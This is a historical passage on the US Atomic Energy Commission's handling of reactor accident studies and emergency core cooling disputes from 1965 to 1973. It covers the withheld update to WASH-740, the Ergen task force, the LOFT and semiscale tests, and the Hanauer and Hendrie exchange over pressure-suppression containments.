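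More operating experience would have lowered the upper limit very slowly. Lowering it to one in 100,000, the most pessimistic expert guess in WASH-740, would have taken the country about 300,000 reactor-years without a catastrophe, or three centuries with a thousand reactors running. The method also treats all reactors as equally dangerous. Only three commercial plants then running were larger than the one in WASH-740, so the record contained little about the larger plants that utilities were ordering.

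The ceiling did not reassure the AEC. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, points out that if each reactor had a one in 500 chance of a major accident per year, a country with 1,000 reactors could expect two a year. The company's analysts wrote that if the risk were that high, there would be "serious reservations about the safety of nuclear reactors."

A second set of estimates was far more optimistic. Walker reports that these "quasi-probabilities", which relied partly on expert judgment, put the chance of a disaster at perhaps as low as one in a billion per reactor-year. Wellock gives a range of one in 100 million to one in ten quadrillion, the latter equivalent to one accident per reactor in several hundred thousand times the age of the universe. He adds that the analysts also used equipment failure data and diagrams of how the plant's systems fit together. Walker's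 figure falls near the pessimistic end of Wellock's range, so a reader of Walker alone would not learn how optimistic the lowest estimates were.

Multiplying small chances together can easily produce extremely low probabilities. If three safety systems each fail one time in a thousand, and nothing can disable more than one of them, all three will fail together one time in a billion. But if a fire or a shared manufacturing fault can disable all three, the real probability may be thousands of times higher. According to Wellock, the regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

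Beck nevertheless cited both sets of estimates in the section on probability that he drafted in January 1965. He wrote that experience and better equipment had made a catastrophe much less likely than in 1957. Although the document was meant to reassure, he also recorded that plants had suffered hundreds of minor incidents in the previous seven years, and that in several cases cracks or corrosion could have led to a serious accident.

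### What the industry saw

In late January, Brookhaven finished its draft on the consequences of an accident. It listed the team's assumptions but gave no damage figures. The scientists wrote only that they had no reason to expect less damage than in WASH-740, and that "conceivably the damages could be substantially greater." Walker calls this summary "understated to the point of being misleading," which is fair because the same scientists had calculated damage of $17 billion.

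Beck sent both drafts to the reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's main association. Officials at Brookhaven and the AEC hoped its members might know of something that would soften the conclusions. Beck asked the committee whether the drafts had missed any important data and whether the AEC should publish the results in detail or in summary.

The committee questioned the assumptions at length. Its chairman, Harold Vann, asked whether the results meant that the country should stop building reactors. Downes said no, and that his team took them to mean that "complete reliance must be placed on engineered safeguards." In other words, with a reactor of this size, public safety depended on the safety equipment working, because the consequences would be intolerable if all of it failed.

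The committee's members suggested reducing the study to a few phrases. Beck thought too many people knew about it for such a short statement to succeed. On February 25, Vann wrote to him questioning the purpose of a report with assumptions he considered so unrealistic. He proposed that other experts re-examine the drafts while the AEC sent Congress a brief statement that the update was not complete. At a meeting of the American Nuclear Society that month, many delegates wanted the AEC to abandon the update altogether. They said people had quoted WASH-740 out of context and done "untold harm."

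There is little evidence of that harm, and WASH-740 seems to have affected the public less than feared. Opponents of the plants at Ravenswood, Bodega Bay and Malibu had seldom mentioned it, and in 1964 utilities were planning much larger reactors than any that existed when the study came out.

The AEC had good reason to ask reactor builders about technical details, but it also asked them whether to publish the update, and did not ask anyone who might live near a reactor. It had handled the ACRS's letter on the Lagoona Beach plant in much the same way in 1956.

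### The commissioners choose a letter

The five commissioners first learned how the update was going and what trouble it was causing on March 17, 1965, when Beck briefed them. They did not want to release Brookhaven's worst case, but they knew that outsiders had heard of the update and that it was tied to the extension of the Price-Anderson Act. They leaned toward Vann's suggestion of a short letter to the Joint Committee.

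Commissioner John Palfrey changed his mind over the following week. He was a law professor who had helped direct an influential study of nuclear insurance for the Atomic Industrial Forum in 1956, so he knew the arguments for the act well. The commissioners were also discussing whether to allow power reactors inside cities, and the regulatory staff briefed them on this on March 22. Three days later Palfrey wrote to his colleagues that the AEC's positions were inconsistent. It was considering reactors in cities, which implied that it could rely on safety equipment, while asking for more insurance, which implied that companies could not. The risk was apparently "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the companies that built and ran the plants. He warned that "we will look still worse" if the AEC also buried or rewrote the Brookhaven reports.

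Defenders of the AEC could partly answer this by noting that a company may reasonably refuse to risk its existence on a very unlikely event, while a person living nearby accepts many larger risks. But the people in the city had not agreed to this risk and could not judge it without the figures. Palfrey's argument for publishing the figures did not depend on whether reactors were dangerous.

By April 21 the commissioners were considering two options. The "Short Form" consisted of a letter from Brookhaven describing its findings in general terms and a letter from the AEC to the Joint Committee. The "Long Form" would add the full drafts on probability and consequences. Neither would include the $17 billion figure or the contaminated area, as Palfrey's side wanted, because Brookhaven had left them out of its draft before the final argument began.

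The commissioners rejected both options and settled on a two-page letter that contained even less than the Short Form. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who had chaired the AEC since 1961, showed a draft to Holifield, who approved it. It is unclear whether Seaborg also told him Brookhaven's figures.

Seaborg sent the letter on June 18, 1965. He wrote that a major accident was even less likely than in 1957, though not impossible, and that the damage could be "substantially more" than WASH-740 had estimated. He concluded that these answers "do not decrease but rather accentuate the need for Price-Anderson extension." Each statement was defensible as a summary of the drafts, but a member of Congress could not have told from the letter whether "substantially more" meant 50 percent more or a hundred times as much. Nor could a member have learned from it that a team of scientists had spent months trying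 to estimate the difference.

### Unfinished, not classified

Five days later Beck described to his steering committee "a long series of complicated maneuvers and negotiations" to produce a document acceptable to all responsible parties. He also told them that the update had not been completed. This was true, since nobody had combined the drafts into a final report, but the commissioners had decided not to finish it.

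The historians do not describe any decision by the AEC to classify the drafts, and Wellock writes that the update "was not secret." Palfrey had mentioned the study in a speech to the Atomic Industrial Forum in December 1964, and Beck had given the drafts to one of the Forum's committees. The AEC held the update back as unfinished work, and the drafts remained unpublished until 1973.

Leaving the report unfinished was in some ways more convenient than classifying it, because officials could tell people that no report existed. To withhold a classified report, the agency would have had to admit that there was one. Congress did not pass the Freedom of Information Act until 1966, so an ordinary citizen had little legal means of getting the drafts.

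The commissioners also tried to keep the drafts out of the news. In June, Ramey learned that reporters for *Nucleonics*, a trade journal, had got scientists at Brookhaven to admit that the study existed. He telephoned the editors and persuaded them not to print anything about it. Industry groups had asked for the finished report, and the commissioners agreed to tell them that there would not be one.

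Meanwhile, the AEC was negotiating with the coal industry. On March 12 the commissioners had discussed how to respond to a campaign that the National Coal Association was preparing against nuclear power. Seaborg had lunch with the association's president, Stephen Dunn, on March 20. Two days later he told Holifield that the coal industry was considering a nationwide attack on reactor safety and the extension of the Price-Anderson Act, and that he believed he had persuaded Dunn to put off asking his board for approval. By May 20 Seaborg was telling an acquaintance about a "truce" under which the coal industry would not attack nuclear power over radiation and the AEC would not attack coal over air pollution.

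Walker finds it unclear whether the AEC made this unwritten agreement with the update in mind. Either way, the agreement made it easier for the AEC to keep quiet about the update, because the coal lobby was the critic the agency feared most. It was also an odd agreement for a safety regulator to make, since the hazards of both industries were real and the public would now hear less about them.

### Pesonen's question

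David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against the Bodega Bay reactor, was not bound by the truce. He had noticed Palfrey's December speech, and in August 1965 he wrote to ask for a copy of the new study. Palfrey sent him Seaborg's letter of June 18. Pesonen replied that the letter did not seem to answer his request, and asked when the public could see the report.

On October 8 Palfrey replied that the AEC had looked again at WASH-740 but that "no new report is in existence or contemplated." This was accurate only if "report" meant a finished and approved one. Palfrey knew that drafts existed, and six months earlier he had urged his colleagues to publish them. He may have felt bound by the majority's decision, but he could have refused to release the drafts without leading Pesonen to think that none existed.

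Pesonen published an article in *The Nation* on October 18. He summarized the findings of WASH-740, described the industry's objections to a new version, and concluded that the AEC "appears to have abandoned or suppressed the updated report." He attributed this to public relations and the wish to get the Price-Anderson Act extended. His account was almost right, though he had not seen the drafts. When people asked the AEC about the article, it repeated what Palfrey had told Pesonen.

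### Ten more years of cover

By then Congress had extended the act. The Joint Committee held three days of hearings in June 1965. Every representative of the utilities and manufacturers testified that the industry could not grow without the government's coverage. The coal industry mostly kept to the truce. Its witnesses mentioned the update only once, in passing, and argued that the fee for the coverage was a subsidy and that victims should be able to sue companies for damage above the limit. Joseph Moody, president of the National Coal Policy Conference, told the committee that appearing before it was one of the more enjoyable and least effective things he did.

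Holifield was more interested in the private insurers, and wanted them to raise their share of the cover from $60 million to $100 million because of the industry's good record. They offered $14 million more and explained that their reserves could not support the rest. As in 1957, the insurers, who had money at stake, were less confident than the industry's advocates, although an insurer with a small reserve has to be careful even about very unlikely losses.

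The Joint Committee unanimously recommended a ten-year extension in August, and Congress passed it soon afterward by a large majority. The total available after an accident stayed at $560 million, but the government's share fell as the private share rose. That sum would have covered about 3 percent of the $17 billion in damage that Brookhaven had calculated, compared with 8 percent of the $7 billion estimated in WASH-740.

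If Congress had seen the new figure, it might well have kept the same limit, as it did after WASH-740. But members who thought the limit too low, or the subsidy too large, would have had a much stronger case, and the committee might have had to explain the choice in public.

The AEC did raise another problem with the act. Under many state laws, victims would have to prove negligence to collect anything, which could take years and might leave the $560 million unspent. In 1966 Congress allowed the AEC to make plant owners give up this and several other legal defenses in return for the cover. The change applied only to an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," which the AEC defined in 1968 as an accident that released a substantial amount of radiation and caused substantial harm outside the plant, for example by killing or hospitalizing five people within thirty days or causing $5 million in damage.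 Victims still had to prove that the accident had caused their injuries, but the change was a real improvement, and it did not require the AEC to publish how bad an accident might be.

### Was it a cover-up?

Walker concludes that withholding the update did little harm to science. It used better computer methods to follow radioactivity through the air, but it mainly confirmed that a large reactor could do more harm than a small one if all its safety systems failed. He still calls the AEC's decision "inept as well as ill-advised," and writes that the agency's commitment to nuclear development "compromised the integrity of its regulatory program."

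Ford goes further in *The cult of the atom*. He accuses senior AEC officials of suppressing alarming reports over many years and pressing their authors to keep quiet, which he calls a "nuclear-safety cover-up." He drew on AEC papers that he and his colleagues at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, obtained through the Freedom of Information Act.

Much of that description fits the 1965 update. The commissioners withheld the findings, one of them persuaded a journal not to print the story, and another misled a citizen who asked a direct question. The charge that the authors were pressured fits less well. Officials from the Division of Reactor Development lobbied for milder assumptions, but Downes did not give way, and Brookhaven itself decided to leave out the deaths. The AEC covered up the size of the danger and the existence of the work, but it did not hide the general conclusion,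 since Seaborg told Congress that an accident could be worse than people had thought.

Walker's first conclusion is probably right about scientists, since reactor experts already knew that a bigger core holds more radioactivity. But Holifield had asked for the update to find out whether the country still needed a law, and the answer also mattered to cities where utilities hoped to build. For Holifield and those cities, the most useful part of the study was Downes's conclusion that everything now depended on the safety equipment, which he had explained to a committee of the nuclear industry.

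## Emergency cooling and the treatment of doubting experts, 1966–1973

### The China syndrome

In early 1965, Kenneth Downes told the nuclear industry that public safety depended on a large reactor's safety equipment. He had simply assumed a hole in the containment. Most reactor experts still believed that the containment would withstand any accident unless someone had left a door open. Over the next two years, the AEC's own advisers worked out how an accident could breach it.

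The ACRS first worried about the pressure vessel around the core. A burst vessel could wreck the cooling systems or throw heavy pieces of steel through the containment. In November 1965 the committee wrote to Seaborg that such a failure was very unlikely but that the industry should inspect vessels more carefully and design plants near cities to survive one. The AEC published the letter with its own statement defending its safety program, which it had never done before. Walker quotes an anonymous industry representative who complained, "We always have to prove—they can just think, opine." The regulatory staff nevertheless wrote stricter guidelines, and by July 1968 the committee found that vessel quality had improved substantially.

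In the summer of 1966 the ACRS reviewed plans for a third reactor at Dresden, near Chicago, and a second at Indian Point, north of New York City. Indian Point II was to produce roughly 2,750 megawatts of heat to generate 916 megawatts of electricity, three times as much electricity as the first reactor there. Just after shutdown, decay heat would still be about 190 megawatts. If a large pipe broke and the emergency cooling failed, the core could melt through the vessel, then through the concrete under the containment and into the ground. Someone joked that it would melt all the way to China, and experts began to call this the China syndrome. The molten fuel might also fall into water and cause a steam explosion, or release substances that could explode.

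Small reactors could melt too, but large ones produced more heat and had relatively less containment space to absorb the pressure, because manufacturers had not enlarged the buildings in proportion to the reactors.

Neither manufacturer had a sure way to stop a molten core. Westinghouse proposed a "core catcher" for Indian Point II, a water-cooled structure under the reactor vessel that would catch the molten fuel and solidify it, but did not consider it proven. General Electric (GE), which was to build Dresden III, proposed no core catcher but added another system for flooding the core. Both companies were relying on the emergency core cooling system (ECCS) to prevent a meltdown.

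According to Wellock, GE wanted to make emergency cooling so redundant that containment designers could assume it would work. The company thought the AEC should accept this as a principle. Robert Richards, a GE executive, dismissed the agency's "almost mystical belief" in containment. GE also argued that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 showed that it was right about this. Clifford Beck replied for the regulatory staff that GE did not see the value of having different kinds of defenses. If the pumps are badly designed, a second set of the same pumps may not help, but a strong building might.

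Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought the discovery had changed the argument for reactor safety. The AEC could no longer claim that even the worst accident would harm nobody outside the plant. It now had to argue that a severe accident was possible but too improbable to worry about, and its attempt to calculate that probability for the 1965 update had failed.

### A letter the committee did not send

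The ACRS decided to approve both plants with better emergency cooling and to send Seaborg a strongly worded letter at the same time. The draft letter, written by mid-August 1966, called for research and new designs that would let a reactor withstand a core melt if the emergency cooling failed. The committee wanted this work well advanced within two years.

The AEC had complained that it got no warning of the pressure vessel letter, so this time the committee showed its draft to Price, who passed it to the commissioners. On September 8 the commissioners asked the committee to withhold it. They feared the public would misunderstand it, and some people were already opposing Indian Point II. Seaborg proposed that a task force study the problem first.

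Several ACRS members protested that they had agreed to approve the plants because the letter would also be sent. The committee gave way, partly because it liked the idea of a task force and partly because it worried that the industry already considered it capricious and overcautious. In October it sent Seaborg a list of research it wanted, with core melting and emergency cooling at the top. The 1957 law required the AEC to publish the committee's reports on individual plants, but did not require it to publish the general warning, which the committee never sent.

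### The Ergen report

William Ergen, an Oak Ridge safety expert and former ACRS member, chaired the task force. Six of its other members came from industry and five from laboratories and institutions that the AEC funded. In December 1966 Ergen warned the ACRS that such a group might produce a report that was "too optimistic."

The AEC had asked for the report within about two months, but the task force took a year. Ergen and a minority of his colleagues thought that many of the conclusions were judgments rather than established facts. They considered writing a dissent but dropped the idea in exchange for revisions. The AEC asked for further changes, and the task force added more reminders that severe accidents were unlikely.

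The report, published in October 1967, was the first official public acknowledgment that a melted core might breach the containment. The task force considered a complete break in the largest cooling pipe, with water pouring from both ends. Without effective emergency cooling, the molten fuel would probably escape the containment within a few hours to a few days. But the task force judged from small laboratory experiments that existing cooling systems, if properly designed, were reliable enough to prevent this. On the ACRS's main question, whether a reactor could be made to survive a melted core, it recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort."

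The AEC released the Ergen report, unlike the 1965 update, but made sure that it attracted little attention. The regulatory staff drafted several press releases, including a long summary of the findings. The commissioners chose the least informative one, which said that the study would be of great value but left out its findings. The agency also withdrew the report's number in the WASH series, which made copies harder to order.

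Price's staff and the ACRS both thought the task force had been too confident. It had also paid little attention to the fuel's cladding, the thin metal tubes that hold the uranium pellets. In most reactors the cladding was mainly zirconium, which melts at about 3,600 degrees Fahrenheit (about 2,000 Celsius) but reacts with steam at much lower temperatures. The reaction gives off heat, which makes the core harder to cool, and hydrogen, which can burn or explode. The reaction also makes the metal brittle. If the tubes then shatter, the fuel can collapse into a heap that water cannot easily penetrate. Joseph Lieberman, who ran safety research for the Division of Reactor Development, told colleagues in February 1968 that for this reason the margin of safety was "not large, at best."

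Despite these doubts, the AEC followed the task force's approach. It shifted its research from molten cores to emergency cooling and loosened its proposed design rules. The 1965 draft had required the containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely, while the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" against such a failure. It made sense to put prevention first, since preventing a meltdown would remove the need to contain a molten core. But the AEC now depended on a system that nobody had tested in a real accident, and it was doing little to find out what would happen if that system failed.

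### Shaw's priorities

The regulatory staff needed the answers, but the Division of Reactor Development, headed by Milton Shaw since 1965, still controlled the research. The regulatory staff joined the ACRS in asking for a study of designs that could survive a melted core, but Shaw and his staff ignored the request. At times the regulators could not find out from his division what an experiment would cost or when it would finish. As late as November 1971, in a letter to Shaw titled *Containment Response Analytical Model Development*, they reported an "immediate need" for better ways to calculate pressure and temperature inside a containment. They were already using such calculations to review new plants.

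The most important experiment was the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT. The AEC was building a small reactor in Idaho, with a heat output of 50 megawatts, in order to drain its cooling water on purpose. At first the plan was to let the core melt and study the results. In 1967 the AEC decided to test whether emergency cooling could prevent the melting. The first big test with nuclear fuel kept receding:

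| Date of the forecast | When the test would take place |
|---|---|
| July 1965 | April 1969 |
| September 1967 | May to December 1971 |
| Early 1970 | Late 1974 |
| Actual date | December 1978 |

The delay up to 1970 had several causes. The change of purpose virtually stopped construction for two years while engineers redesigned the equipment. Phillips Petroleum, the contractor in Idaho, failed to hire enough good engineers, and the Idaho Nuclear Corporation took over most of the work. Shaw also insisted on very strict quality standards for LOFT's parts. Phillips objected that this was a poor use of time and money for a reactor intended to undergo an accident. Shaw reasonably answered that a faulty part could ruin the experiment, but his standards did add to the delay and the cost.

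Money was also a problem, because the Vietnam War and new social programs were straining the federal budget. Shaw had to choose between ordinary water-cooled reactors and the fast breeder, the type built at Lagoona Beach, and he favored the breeder. The AEC had spent more than $30 million a year on safety research for water-cooled reactors in the mid-1960s, but it spent about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971, while dozens of these reactors were under construction or review. It spent $5.2 million on breeder safety in 1969 and $7 million in 1970, although no commercial breeder of the planned type existed. The Idaho Nuclear Corporation laid off researchers, and some of its researchers wondered whether they had enough money left to run technically sound experiments.

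Like Shaw, the commissioners and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted the breeder quickly, and Walker concludes that even loud protests from the regulatory staff would have been futile. Budget officials asked why the AEC needed more safety research when it was already licensing reactors as safe. Manufacturers thought most of the research was unnecessary, so they did not want to pay for it either. The Atomic Industrial Forum argued against studying extreme accidents on the grounds that "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur."

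### The cooling tests of 1970–71

While LOFT was under construction, researchers in Idaho prepared for it by running smaller tests in a model they called "semiscale." In November and December 1970 they used it to test emergency cooling four times. The model's core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and had electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. The researchers heated the core, let the cooling water escape through a break, and then injected emergency water.

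Very little of the emergency water reached the core. High-pressure steam from the escaping coolant blocked the water's path, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break. In February 1971 the Idaho Nuclear Corporation reported that its preliminary analysis showed "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant."

The tests did not prove that the same thing would happen in a power plant. A commercial reactor had two to four loops of pipe carrying water through the core, so if one broke, emergency water could still arrive through another. The model had only one loop, and its size and internal channels were also very different from a real reactor's.

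But nobody had expected this result. Engineers could not break a pipe in a full-sized reactor, so they relied on computer programs, and the tests cast doubt on the methods behind those programs. One scientist involved said they were fairly sure they could flood a real core, but that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have." Critics went beyond the evidence when they concluded that emergency cooling would fail, as did officials when they dismissed the tests because the model was crude, since they had no better experiment that showed the whole system working.

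Oak Ridge researchers had meanwhile been overheating fuel rods, and their results were also worse than expected. The industry's experiments had suggested that the cladding would swell by no more than 60 percent, but Oak Ridge found that it could swell by more than 100 percent, enough to block the flow of water between the rods. Manufacturers maintained that the cladding would survive up to 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit. In the Oak Ridge tests, it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or after thirty-five minutes at 1,950. A safe limit therefore had to account for time as well as temperature.

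Price asked a task force to review the methods for predicting how emergency cooling would perform. Its leader was Stephen Hanauer, a former professor of nuclear engineering and former ACRS chairman who now advised the director of regulation. One of Shaw's assistants told Hanauer that the researchers had taken the semiscale model apart to build a better one and had no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve people supporting LOFT would also lose their jobs within months unless more money arrived. Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

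The AEC tried to keep the results to itself while the task force worked. By law it had to keep the Joint Committee fully informed, but Seaborg wrote to the committee about the problem only after two of its members had heard of it on a visit to Idaho. On May 26, 1971, the *Washington Post* reported the tests on its front page. After years of cutting this research, the AEC asked for emergency funds, and the budget office gave it an extra $2 million. George Kavanagh, the AEC official to whom Shaw reported, thought it needed another $30 million or $40 million.

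### The interim criteria

On June 19, 1971, the AEC announced "interim criteria" for emergency cooling that took effect at once. After a loss-of-coolant accident, the cladding could not exceed 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit, it had to cool before it became brittle, and no more than 1 percent of it could react with water or steam. Manufacturers also had to assume that any emergency water injected while the original coolant was still rushing out would be lost, which excluded between a quarter and a third of the supply from their calculations.

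The criteria effectively limited how much heat a reactor could produce, and the AEC expected some plants to reduce power, by as much as 7 or 8 percent at two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida. Shaw thought the criteria too conservative. The ACRS generally approved of them but called them "an interim solution only."

The AEC issued its interim criteria for emergency cooling before Hanauer's group had finished its report, and Walker attributes the hurry mainly to politics. More than fifty plant applications were under review, the Joint Committee was about to hold hearings on slow licensing, and President Nixon had just endorsed the breeder reactor in an energy message. The AEC also wanted to reassure the boards that ruled on individual licenses. Seaborg wrote of "an immediate problem to solve with respect to the attitudes of licensing boards."

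The Oak Ridge results made the new limit hard to defend. At 2,300 degrees the cladding would probably become brittle within two to thirty-five minutes. The criteria set no time limit and required only that the cladding cool before it became brittle, which engineers could not yet predict with confidence. William Cottrell, who ran Oak Ridge's safety program, privately told the AEC that his staff doubted whether the 2,300-degree limit would prevent brittleness under all conditions. Cottrell had objected in 1964 that Downes's assumptions were too pessimistic, so the AEC could hardly dismiss him as an opponent of nuclear power. Some members of Hanauer's own task force also considered the computer programs unreliable.

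In July 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists publicly reported that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" in an accident, and called on the AEC to stop issuing operating licenses until it had resolved the question. In December, the board considering a license for Indian Point II announced that it did not have enough information to grant one, given the uncertainties about the cooling system and the criteria.

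### The hearings

The AEC moved the dispute to a single national hearing on the cooling rules, which ran from January 27, 1972, to July 25, 1973, and included about six months of sessions. Daniel Ford, an economist, and Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the technical case for a coalition of groups that opposed the rules. They had few resources. Kendall recalled in an American Institute of Physics interview (*Henry Kendall*) that the Union of Concerned Scientists had shrunk from many hundreds of nominal members in 1969 to a handful.

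Their organization's reports had already argued that the AEC licensed large plants before establishing that emergency cooling, the last defense against a meltdown, worked. The reports called the AEC's computer programs "highly inadequate" and objected that its criteria assumed the fuel would keep its shape, which was one of the main things in doubt. They also argued that the 2,300-degree temperature limit was too high. Most of the evidence came from the AEC's own laboratories, which made it difficult for the agency to dismiss. The claim that the cooling was likely to fail was much weaker, because it depended on treating the small semiscale tests as a forecast of how a full-size reactor would behave.

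Experts who worked for the AEC or its contractors supported part of the case. Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of the regulatory staff had advised against the interim criteria in 1971 and repeated their doubts at the hearing. Philip Rittenhouse, who studied fuel cladding at Oak Ridge, testified that many colleagues at the laboratories and in the AEC shared his reservations. These witnesses said that nobody could yet calculate the performance of the emergency cooling well enough to be confident that it would work, though they did not generally conclude that it would fail.

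The AEC damaged its reputation by the way it treated experts who doubted its position. Opponents accused it of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with it, and Wellock writes that it came across as a zealous promoter of nuclear power without a commitment to safety. Ford later charged that officials pressed worried experts to keep quiet, which fits these years better than it fits the 1965 update. The commissioners had persuaded the ACRS to hold back a letter, and the agency had kept the semiscale results from its oversight committee.

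The AEC and the manufacturers replied that their calculations were conservative because they assumed that the largest pipe would break completely, that no emergency water would reach the core while the coolant was escaping, and that all the fuel rods would get equally hot. A real accident would almost certainly be milder in at least one of these ways. Other experiments, including some on sprays that cool the core from above, had matched the predictions. This was a serious argument, but a pessimistic assumption about one part of an accident makes up for a mistake about another only if the mistake is small enough, and in 1972 nobody knew how large the mistakes might be.

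### The final rule and the LOFT results

The AEC issued its final rule in December 1973:

| Subject | Interim criteria, 1971 | Final rule, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F (1,260°C) | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Brittleness | The cladding must cool before it becomes brittle | No more than 17 percent of its thickness may oxidize |
| Reaction with water or steam | No more than 1 percent of the cladding | Hydrogen equivalent to no more than 1 percent |

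The lower temperature was a modest concession to the critics. The 17 percent limit addressed Oak Ridge's findings more directly, because the amount of metal that oxidizes depends on both temperature and time. The rule also prescribed how manufacturers should do parts of the calculation. They had to assume, for example, 20 percent more decay heat than the standard figures.

The Federation of American Scientists (1975) quoted a report according to which "many (if not most)" of those involved in reactor design considered the AEC's criteria excessively conservative. But according to the same report, no computer program could adequately describe how water would flow through a reactor in abnormal conditions, which is a good reason to want a wide margin. In 1975, AIP reported, a reactor safety study group led by Harold Lewis and partly funded by the AEC found no basis for "substantial short-range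 concern" about water-cooled reactors, but also no fully satisfactory way to quantify the important safety questions.

LOFT finally ran its first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in December 1978. By then the regulator had its own research office. Emergency water reached the core and cooled it, and the cladding peaked at a little under 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit, less than half the legal limit of 2,200 degrees. The cladding got hotter in later tests of large pipe breaks but stayed below the limit.

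The manufacturers and the AEC had therefore probably been right that their calculations for a large pipe break were conservative. LOFT produced less than a fiftieth of Indian Point II's heat, so engineers still had to calculate how a full-sized plant would behave, but it was a far better model than the nine-inch core. The AEC could not have known in 1971 that the calculations were conservative, partly because its own priorities had delayed the experiment. The doubters had mostly been asking for this kind of evidence.

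### Hanauer's memo and Hendrie's answer

During the hearings, Hanauer raised a separate problem inside the agency, concerning containments that rely on pressure suppression. Some containments, called "dry," are large and strong enough to hold all the steam from a broken pipe. Pressure-suppression containments are smaller and weaker because they turn the steam back into water. In GE's designs the steam bubbles through a pool, and in one of Westinghouse's it flows over ice. This works only if the steam passes through the water or ice as fast as it escapes from the reactor. Steam that bypasses them can raise the pressure beyond what the building can withstand.

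On September 20, 1972, Hanauer recommended in *Pressure-Suppression Containments* that the AEC discourage these designs and stop accepting them in new construction permit applications after a certain date, perhaps two years away. He noted that inspectors had recently found five valves stuck partly open at the Quad Cities 2 plant in Illinois, and that a valve stuck open could let steam bypass the pool. The plant's owners had added indicators to show whether the valves were closed, but the indicators had failed to show the problem. He also wrote that hydrogen was more dangerous in a smaller building, because the same amount made up a larger share of the air. Finally, he cited the staff's recent conclusion that both GE and the AEC had been misreading GE's ten-year-old test results.

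Hanauer acknowledged that the designs had some safety advantages. The pool would remove some radioactive iodine from the steam, for instance, though he found GE's claim that it would reduce the iodine by a factor of 30,000 "hard to swallow." He also praised a newer GE design that used a water seal instead of the troublesome valves.

Joseph Hendrie, another senior member of the regulatory staff, answered on September 25 in a short note to John O'Leary, who ran reactor licensing. Hendrie (1972) called a ban "attractive" in some ways and praised the "brute simplicity" of dry containments. But the whole nuclear field, including the regulatory staff and the ACRS, had accepted pressure suppression. Reversing that policy, he wrote, "could well be the end of nuclear power." It would cast doubt on plants already running, might prevent the AEC from licensing others then under review, and would cause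 "more turmoil than I can stand thinking about."

Hendrie was probably right about the turmoil. Hanauer's proposal applied only to future applications, but neighbors of existing plants would have asked why a design that was too risky for the next reactor was acceptable for theirs. Many experts' acceptance of the design was also some evidence in its favor. But Hendrie did not answer any of Hanauer's technical points in his note. Protecting the future of nuclear power was a promoter's concern, and a safety regulator was using it to decide a safety question. The AEC did not adopt the ban. Its staff may have had better technical reasons than Hendrie gave in this short note to a colleague.

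Hendrie was chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by the time his note became public. The *Washington Star* reported that the NRC released the note on June 22, 1978, after prodding from Congress, and that it had earlier withheld key portions from the Union of Concerned Scientists. George Miller, a California congressman, reprinted the article in the *Congressional Record* under the title *Are Nuclear Plants Safe?* (1978).

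The release date of Hanauer's memo is less certain. In 2011 the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote that it had obtained the 1972 documents under the Freedom of Information Act and released them in October 1972, a month after the exchange. This may be true of Hanauer's memo, though it cannot be true of the complete text of Hendrie's note if the *Star* was correct. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical update on pressure suppression type containments*, written to answer Hanauer's concerns, noted that members of Congress and the public had "recently" begun discussing them. This suggests that the memo attracted wide attention only around 1978, whenever it first came out.

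In a letter to Senator Gary Hart that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) made public, Hendrie defended other internal notes he had written between 1972 and 1974. He said they were often cryptic, that he sometimes attempted "wry humor" in them, and that outsiders could easily misread them. That may also explain the tone of his answer to Hanauer, but the answer still lacked a technical argument. Hanauer stayed in government and by 1979 was running the NRC's program on unresolved safety issues.

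## How the update came out, and the study meant to answer it, 1969–1979

### A promise in place of a report

The AEC refused to give David Pesonen the 1965 update. Wellock writes that it turned down other requests from the antinuclear movement in the following years. Mike Gravel, the junior senator from Alaska, also asked for the update in 1970. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a short history for the NRC, traces Gravel's hostility back to the AEC's thermonuclear weapons tests on Amchitka, an Aleutian island, which he opposed before he turned to reactors.

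The commissioners refused him too, but a senator could make more trouble than Pesonen, so they promised him "an entirely new revision" of WASH-740. They had not started the revision, but promising it let them keep withholding the study they already had. In early 1971 they divided the work. The Division of Reactor Development and Technology was to explain the agency's approach to safety, and the regulatory staff was to estimate the probability of an accident and the damage it could cause. The plan called for a few people and about $200,000. The regulatory staff had dozens of license applications to review and made no progress.

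### Why the AEC needed a probability

Since 1966 the AEC's case for reactors had depended on a core melt being very unlikely, but it had no calculation of the odds that it trusted. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed how useful one might be. He used accident records, disease statistics and insurance tables to compare the risks and benefits of many technologies, and concluded that nuclear power was safer than almost any of the others. He thought this method could give a rough answer to "How safe is safe enough?" But it relied on records of past harm, such as deaths in car crashes, and there had been no large reactor accident to provide comparable data.

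The law soon gave the AEC a more pressing reason. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required federal agencies to issue statements describing the environmental effects of projects they approved. The AEC omitted the worst reactor accidents, which it called Class 9, from its statements because it judged their probability to be about one in 100 million. In 1971 a federal appeals court ordered it to consider a broader range of hazards. The new Environmental Protection Agency also wanted the AEC to justify the omission with more than its own judgment. In March 1973, officials from the president's Council on Environmental Quality passed on the complaint that if the AEC was telling the world these accidents were incredible, it should explain why.

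The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was also under pressure, because other congressional committees were starting to claim a say over nuclear power. Saul Levine, an AEC official on loan to the Joint Committee, suggested that it ask for a study of accident risks, which would let it hold hearings and propose legislation. In October 1971 the committee asked the Division of Reactor Development and Technology for its half of the stalled project, and in December the committee's staff pressed the regulators for theirs. The committee, one of the AEC's oldest allies, now supported the study that Gravel had forced the agency to promise.

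### What the officials wanted

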